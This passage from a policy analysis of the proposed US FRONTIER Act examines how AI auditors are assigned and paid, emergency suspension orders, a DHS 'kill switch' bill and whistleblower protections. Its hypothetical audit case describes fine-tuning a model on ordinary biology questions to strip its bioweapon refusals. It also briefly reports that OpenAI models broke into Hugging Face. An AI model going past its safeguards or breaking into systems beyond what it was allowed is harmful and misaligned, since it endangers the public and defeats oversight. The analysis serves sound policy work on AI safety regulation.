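Under Trahan's November summary, the government would assign evaluators to developers. If one of three independent verification organizations (IVOs) is known to be lenient, a developer that wants an easy assessment can choose it every time. Under random assignment, the developer has a one in three chance of getting it. More importantly, a reputation for leniency no longer brings in business, so the other two have less reason to relax their standards.

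Assigning IVOs purely at random might send one with no nuclear expertise to a developer whose main problem is nuclear, so officials would have to draw only from qualified IVOs. The developer should be able to object to a real conflict of interest, such as an IVO leader who used to work for a competitor, but not to an IVO just because it expects a tough evaluation.

A larger concern is political favoritism. If the administration chose the evaluators, an official could send the most lenient one to a company the president likes and the strictest to one he dislikes. A public lottery among qualified IVOs would largely prevent this. Assigning IVOs would also make over-warning worse if the license rule stayed the same, because an IVO would no longer have to worry about annoying its client.

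### Pooled fees, rotation and waiting periods

Assignment works better with a central pool, as in Gujarat. If each of the 25 assessors on a permanent team costs $400,000 a year, five teams would cost $50 million a year, or $10 million per developer. Very large developers spend an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, so each one's contribution would be at most about 0.3 percent of that. The government would set each fee in advance according to the work involved, and the developer couldn't reduce it after a bad report. The fee would have to be high enough, though, or IVOs would skip tests as Gujarat's cheap auditors did.

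The users of a report could pay for it instead. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake. But investors have a reason to buy ratings because their own money is at risk, while nobody buys a report on behalf of all the people a pandemic might kill. Donors could pay, as they have for much of METR's work, but an evaluator that takes no fee may still need the developer's goodwill for access to its models.

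Rotation would make a developer change IVOs every few years. This would limit how much business an IVO could lose by being honest and bring in people who may notice what their predecessors missed. But Gujarat's old system already had a three-year limit, and auditors still lied. An auditor who must leave one plant still has a reason to be lenient, because it wants other plants to hire it. Rotation also loses knowledge, since a new IVO might need months to understand a developer's computing records. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business. Having the government assign each IVO to a developer for three years would be a reasonable compromise.

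Waiting periods address the conflicts of interest of individual assessors. An assessor who hopes to work at Anthropic next year may not want to upset the people who would hire her. Sarbanes-Oxley sets a one-year waiting period for auditors who move into a client's top financial jobs. The July text has no express waiting period, but the under secretary could include one in the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs.

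Staff moving from the overseer to the firms it inspects can be just as harmful. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB who helped it learn in advance which of its audits the inspectors would examine. In 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on training exams. Back-checks work only if the auditor doesn't know in advance which results the examiners will repeat.

So few people in AI are qualified that a long ban on later jobs at AI companies could keep good researchers from becoming assessors. A one-year ban on assessment leaders joining companies they assessed would probably be enough. The pool could pay part of their salary during that year.

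If Congress could adopt only one of these remedies, it should be assignment combined with pooled fees. Rotation and waiting periods are useful additions, but on their own they still let the developer choose its auditor.

### Why would OpenAI support audits?

In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its requirement for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company had previously supported state AI laws but never a federal mandate for outside assessment. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, announced the endorsement at a meeting with lawmakers in Washington.

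OpenAI may believe that audits would make AI safer, and it also has an ordinary commercial reason to support them. A company that pays for careful outside checks is at a disadvantage if its competitors don't, and a legal duty removes that disadvantage by making all of them pay.

Critics of the industry often see such support as an attempt to shape the rules and burden smaller competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". That accusation applies less to the FRONTIER Act's audits, because the bill exempts companies that spend less than $1 billion on AI over three years.

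More plausibly, large developers want mild federal audits to replace stricter state ones. The July text would have done this and let developers choose their own assessors. A favorable report from a licensed IVO could also help a developer defend itself in court after an accident.

OpenAI endorsed the proposal in September, two months before Trahan's summary proposed letting states go further and no longer letting developers choose their evaluators. A company that mainly wanted a friendly auditor would have good reason to oppose both changes, so OpenAI's position on them will be better evidence of its motives than its earlier endorsement.

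## What would happen when an audit finds a serious danger?

Alder, a hypothetical developer, is very large, so a licensed private assessor (an IVO) reviews it all year. In February the IVO discovers a serious flaw in Alder's model. The model refuses to help with dangerous viruses, but a customer can remove the refusals by fine-tuning it on 200 ordinary biology questions. The fine-tuned model will guide a novice through most of the laboratory work. The IVO recommends that Alder close its fine-tuning service, which earns $3 million a day, until Alder can detect customers who do this.

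### The first 30 days

Under the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the IVO must send its report to Alder and the under secretary at the same time. Suppose both receive it on March 1. Alder can't hide the finding from the government, but it doesn't have to stop selling anything.

By March 15 Alder must tell the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations. Alder replies that it will check the identity of new fine-tuning customers and keep the service open. The IVO then has seven days to give Alder a signed opinion on whether this is adequate. On March 22 the IVO answers that the response is inadequate, because existing customers can still remove the refusals and knowing a customer's real name doesn't reveal what they intend to do.

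By March 31 Alder must send the under secretary a follow-up report with its framework, a summary of the main findings and the IVO's opinion. By the same date it must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report. Missing any of these deadlines could cost Alder up to $1 million a day for each violation.

However, the duty to publish doesn't cover the IVO's opinion of March 22. A hospital that uses the model could read about the flaw on March 31 without learning that the IVO considers Alder's answer inadequate. Congress could easily fix this by requiring developers to publish the opinion too.

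### Could Alder refuse?

The July text doesn't plainly require Alder to close the service, even after the IVO's opinion. Two passages suggest such a duty. One requires Alder to describe what it will do "to implement the corrective actions", and the other mentions "corrective action obligations". But ignoring a recommendation isn't among the violations the bill lists as grounds for a fine under the adequacy rules. Section 3(c)(4) requires the under secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it belongs to a passage about licensing IVOs. Even if those rules required Alder to act, breaking them isn't on the list of violations that can lead to a fine.

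Alder would therefore take a bigger legal risk by lying about a fix than by refusing to make one. It could be fined for a material misrepresentation if it told the under secretary that it would close the service but never meant to, whereas it would probably have complied if it honestly answered that closing the service would cost too much.

The rules are stricter about a developer's own promises. A large developer must comply with its published framework, and a court can order it to. The government could therefore sue Larch, the smaller hypothetical developer, for leaving its test environment connected to the internet, because Larch had promised not to. Alder's flaw is far more dangerous, but the government would have a much weaker case against Alder unless Alder had written the fix into its framework.

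Alder would still be under some pressure. The under secretary could order another assessment to check whether anything had changed, and anyone who later sued Alder could use the published finding. Many companies would give in, but one in a close race with its competitors might accept a bad report to keep about $1.1 billion a year in revenue.

### Orders to fix a specific problem

Trahan's November summary would close this gap by letting officials order specific corrections. After reading Alder's response, an official could order Alder to close the fine-tuning service until its detection worked, while leaving the rest of the model on sale. Because the order would come from the government, it would also avoid the constitutional problem of one private company giving orders to another.

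Officials could order the wrong correction, though. Closing the service would also cut off vaccine researchers who fine-tune the model, and Alder might know a cheaper solution, such as testing every fine-tuned copy before the customer can use it. A good order would state the result Alder must achieve and give the company a few days to propose another way to achieve it.

The bill's exact wording will matter a great deal. If Alder could suspend the order by appealing, and the appeal took a year, Alder would be almost as free to ignore the IVO as under the July text.

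### When the danger can't wait

Suppose that on April 10 the IVO discovers someone using a fine-tuned copy of Alder's model to plan a real attack. If the IVO determines that the model's inadequate safeguards pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The 72 hours start when the IVO makes its determination, not when it first finds evidence. An IVO nervous about costing its client hundreds of millions of dollars could delay its determination by testing for another week. Compliance auditors have no duty to refer a danger, so at a company like Larch the government might have to rely on the developer's own incident report.

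The secretary can issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model's development, deployment or internal use. Alder would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger is too close to allow it. The order can be narrow, for instance suspending only the fine-tuning service while letting Alder's safety team keep using the model to work on a repair.

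| Days after Alder receives the order | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 3 | Four congressional committees must have a copy |
| 10 | Last day for Alder to request a hearing |
| 40 | Latest date for the secretary's decision, if Alder asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order ends, unless a final order has already replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 ends, unless the secretary renews it |

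If Alder waits until day 10, a secretary who takes the full 30 days to decide has only five days left to issue a final order. He can issue it only while the provisional order is in force, and he can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. These limits protect Alder from a string of temporary suspensions, but they also mean that a missed deadline could put a dangerous model back on sale.

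At the hearing, the secretary must share all the information he relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. But the secretary or an officer he picks runs the hearing, so the department that suspended the model also judges whether the suspension was justified.

Before there is a final order, a court can review the provisional one only if the developer makes a constitutional claim. Once there is a final order, Alder could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order would stay in force unless the judge decided otherwise, and the judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, not because its scientific conclusion was debatable. The secretary can renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but every renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

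Violating an emergency order would cost Alder up to $10 million per violation per day. Its fine-tuning service earns less than that, so defying a narrow order would lose money. If the whole model earned $30 million a day, a single daily fine might not be enough to deter it. Alder's executives would probably worry more about the criminal penalty of up to 10 years in prison for a willful violation. The government could also get an injunction just by showing that Alder had violated the order or was about to.

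The bill defines its key term, "imminent catastrophic risk", loosely as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a chance of disaster. Read literally, the definition covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster could be ten years away. A court would probably require more, since "imminent" would otherwise add almost nothing. Congress could remove the doubt by requiring a real chance of disaster within a set period, such as the next six months.

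### The only federal route

Under the July text, no federal official, including the president, could use any other means to restrict a developer's model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ignore an order that bypassed the procedure and sue to block it. A president might claim that the Constitution gives him emergency powers, but courts have been skeptical of such claims when Congress has chosen a different procedure. In 1952, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

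A recent case shows why a developer would want this protection. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In response, Anthropic removed Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. An essay for the Harvard Law Review points out that the department had effectively withdrawn a technology worldwide with a secret letter sent without warning.

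Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require a review (S&P Global, 2026). On June 26 the department let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, after 18 days (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

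The FRONTIER Act might not have prevented any of this. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The bill's clause covers only restrictions based at least in substantial part on an imminent catastrophic risk. A future secretary could therefore avoid the hearing and deadlines by sending an export-control letter. The developer could argue that the secretary's real concern was a catastrophic cyberattack, but it would have to convince a judge.

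Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The emergency procedure in the July text is much closer to such a process than the June letter was. But even under that procedure, an 18-day suspension could easily end before any court looked at the evidence.

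### The House "kill switch" bill

On July 23, 2026, the day the FRONTIER Act was introduced, a bipartisan group in the House introduced a second bill with a shutdown power. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm". The bill's sponsors cited the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the government could also restrict a model without shutting it down.

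The test for when officials can act matters more than which department has the power. A model can be capable of causing a catastrophe for years while good safeguards prevent one. A test based on capability lets officials step in before anyone is planning an attack, but it might also let them shut down most of the leading models at once. The FRONTIER Act's test sounds narrower, but its loose definition of "imminent" reduces the difference.

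Homeland Security does have an advantage in cyber emergencies, because it includes CISA, but the Commerce Department has CAISI's testers.

Passing both bills could create a serious conflict. The FRONTIER Act would bar other laws from authorizing a restriction on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk unless they expressly mention its emergency section. Without that mention, a developer could argue that Homeland Security had lost its power in the cases where the danger was most imminent. It would be simpler to let Homeland Security request an order from the Commerce Secretary, who would have to answer within a day.

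### Wrongful shutdown or fatal delay?

A rough calculation shows why narrow orders are useful. Suppose an attack with Alder's model would kill 10,000 people. At $13 million per life, the loss would be $130 billion. If suspending the whole model removes the danger and costs $30 million a day in lost revenue, the suspension is justified when the daily chance of an attack is above about 1 in 4,300. Suspending only the fine-tuning service costs $3 million a day, so it is justified above about 1 in 43,000. Nobody can measure these chances precisely, but a secretary needs much less evidence to issue the narrow order.

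A shutdown can also do harm beyond lost revenue. Axios reported that the loss of Anthropic's models in June had hurt the cyber capabilities of American allies. If a hospital's security team depends on a model to find intruders, suspending the model overnight could put patients at risk. An order that gave such users a week to switch would often be safer than one that cut off everyone at once.

Political misuse of emergency orders is also a danger. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, describes the new under secretary as potentially one of the most important figures in the world for regulating frontier AI. But the Commerce Secretary only has to consult the under secretary on emergency orders and can ignore the advice. A president who disliked Alder could press the secretary to suspend its model. A 45-day suspension would cost Alder $1.35 billion, and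 the bill provides no compensation if the order turns out to be unjustified.

A president could also protect a company he liked, because the secretary doesn't have to answer an IVO's referral. The secretary's regular reports to Congress need to cover the orders he issued but not the referrals he ignored, so outsiders might never learn that an IVO had warned of an attack.

Delay is still the worse mistake when the harm is irreversible. The government could compensate Alder for a wrongful suspension, but it couldn't undo a pandemic. The secretary should therefore keep the power to act within hours. Congress could make abuse harder without slowing down urgent orders. It could let a court review a provisional order after two weeks, while the order stays in force. It could also require the secretary to answer every referral in writing within three days and send a copy to Congress.

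### When the weights are already public

An emergency order can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, but it would require Alder to take down its download page and stop releasing updates. This would keep some people from getting the model, at least until an unrelated website offered a copy. Many of those who already have the model won't own the hardware to run it.

Once copies of the model have spread, the government would do better to protect the likely targets. It could warn companies that make DNA to order about the sequences an attacker might request, or help software makers repair the flaws the model can exploit. These measures work no matter who has a copy, but they take time, and some targets are hard to protect.

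The order would be far more valuable before publication, when the secretary could still prevent the first download. To help the secretary learn of a danger in time, Congress could require very large developers to give their IVO 30 days to examine a model before publishing its weights. This would also delay harmless releases, but a month is a short wait before a decision that nobody can reverse.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from how a developer stores a model, but the emergency power covers only development, deployment and internal use. If Alder's weights were easy to steal, the secretary could forbid Alder to use the model until it improved its security, but Alder could comply by switching the model off and leaving the weights on the same badly protected server. Adding "storage" to the emergency power would fix this.

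### Employees who know what the auditor doesn't

Suppose Alder gave its IVO a list of tests but removed two with alarming results. The IVO may never notice, but the engineer who ran those two tests knows about them. Audits depend on people like her, and the July text does very little to help her.

The bill's confidential reporting channel covers only critical safety incidents, and a doctored list of tests isn't one. The engineer could still write to the Attorney General, as anyone can, but Alder could fire her for it unless another law protected her. If only three people knew about the missing tests, keeping her name confidential wouldn't protect her much.

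The protections that the sponsors dropped after the June draft would have made the leading state laws against retaliation a national standard, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

The later proposals might not restore them. Under Trahan's November revision, the engineer's rights would depend on whether the bill's wording covered contractors, overrode nondisclosure agreements, and allowed her to get her job back. A proposal from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn would let developers' employees report critical safety incidents anonymously to the Department of Homeland Security. That channel is useful, but like the one in the July text, it is for incidents and might not cover a doctored list.

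Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would let a worker who lost her job for reporting an AI danger or violation complain to the Labor Department and seek reinstatement and double back pay. Congress could add similar protections against retaliation to the FRONTIER Act.

Developers might worry that employees would use such a law to leak trade secrets or settle personal scores. Congress could address much of this concern by protecting confidential reports to the government and the IVO, but not disclosures of trade secrets to the press. Including the IVO matters because it could ask Alder for the two missing tests the same day it received the engineer's report.
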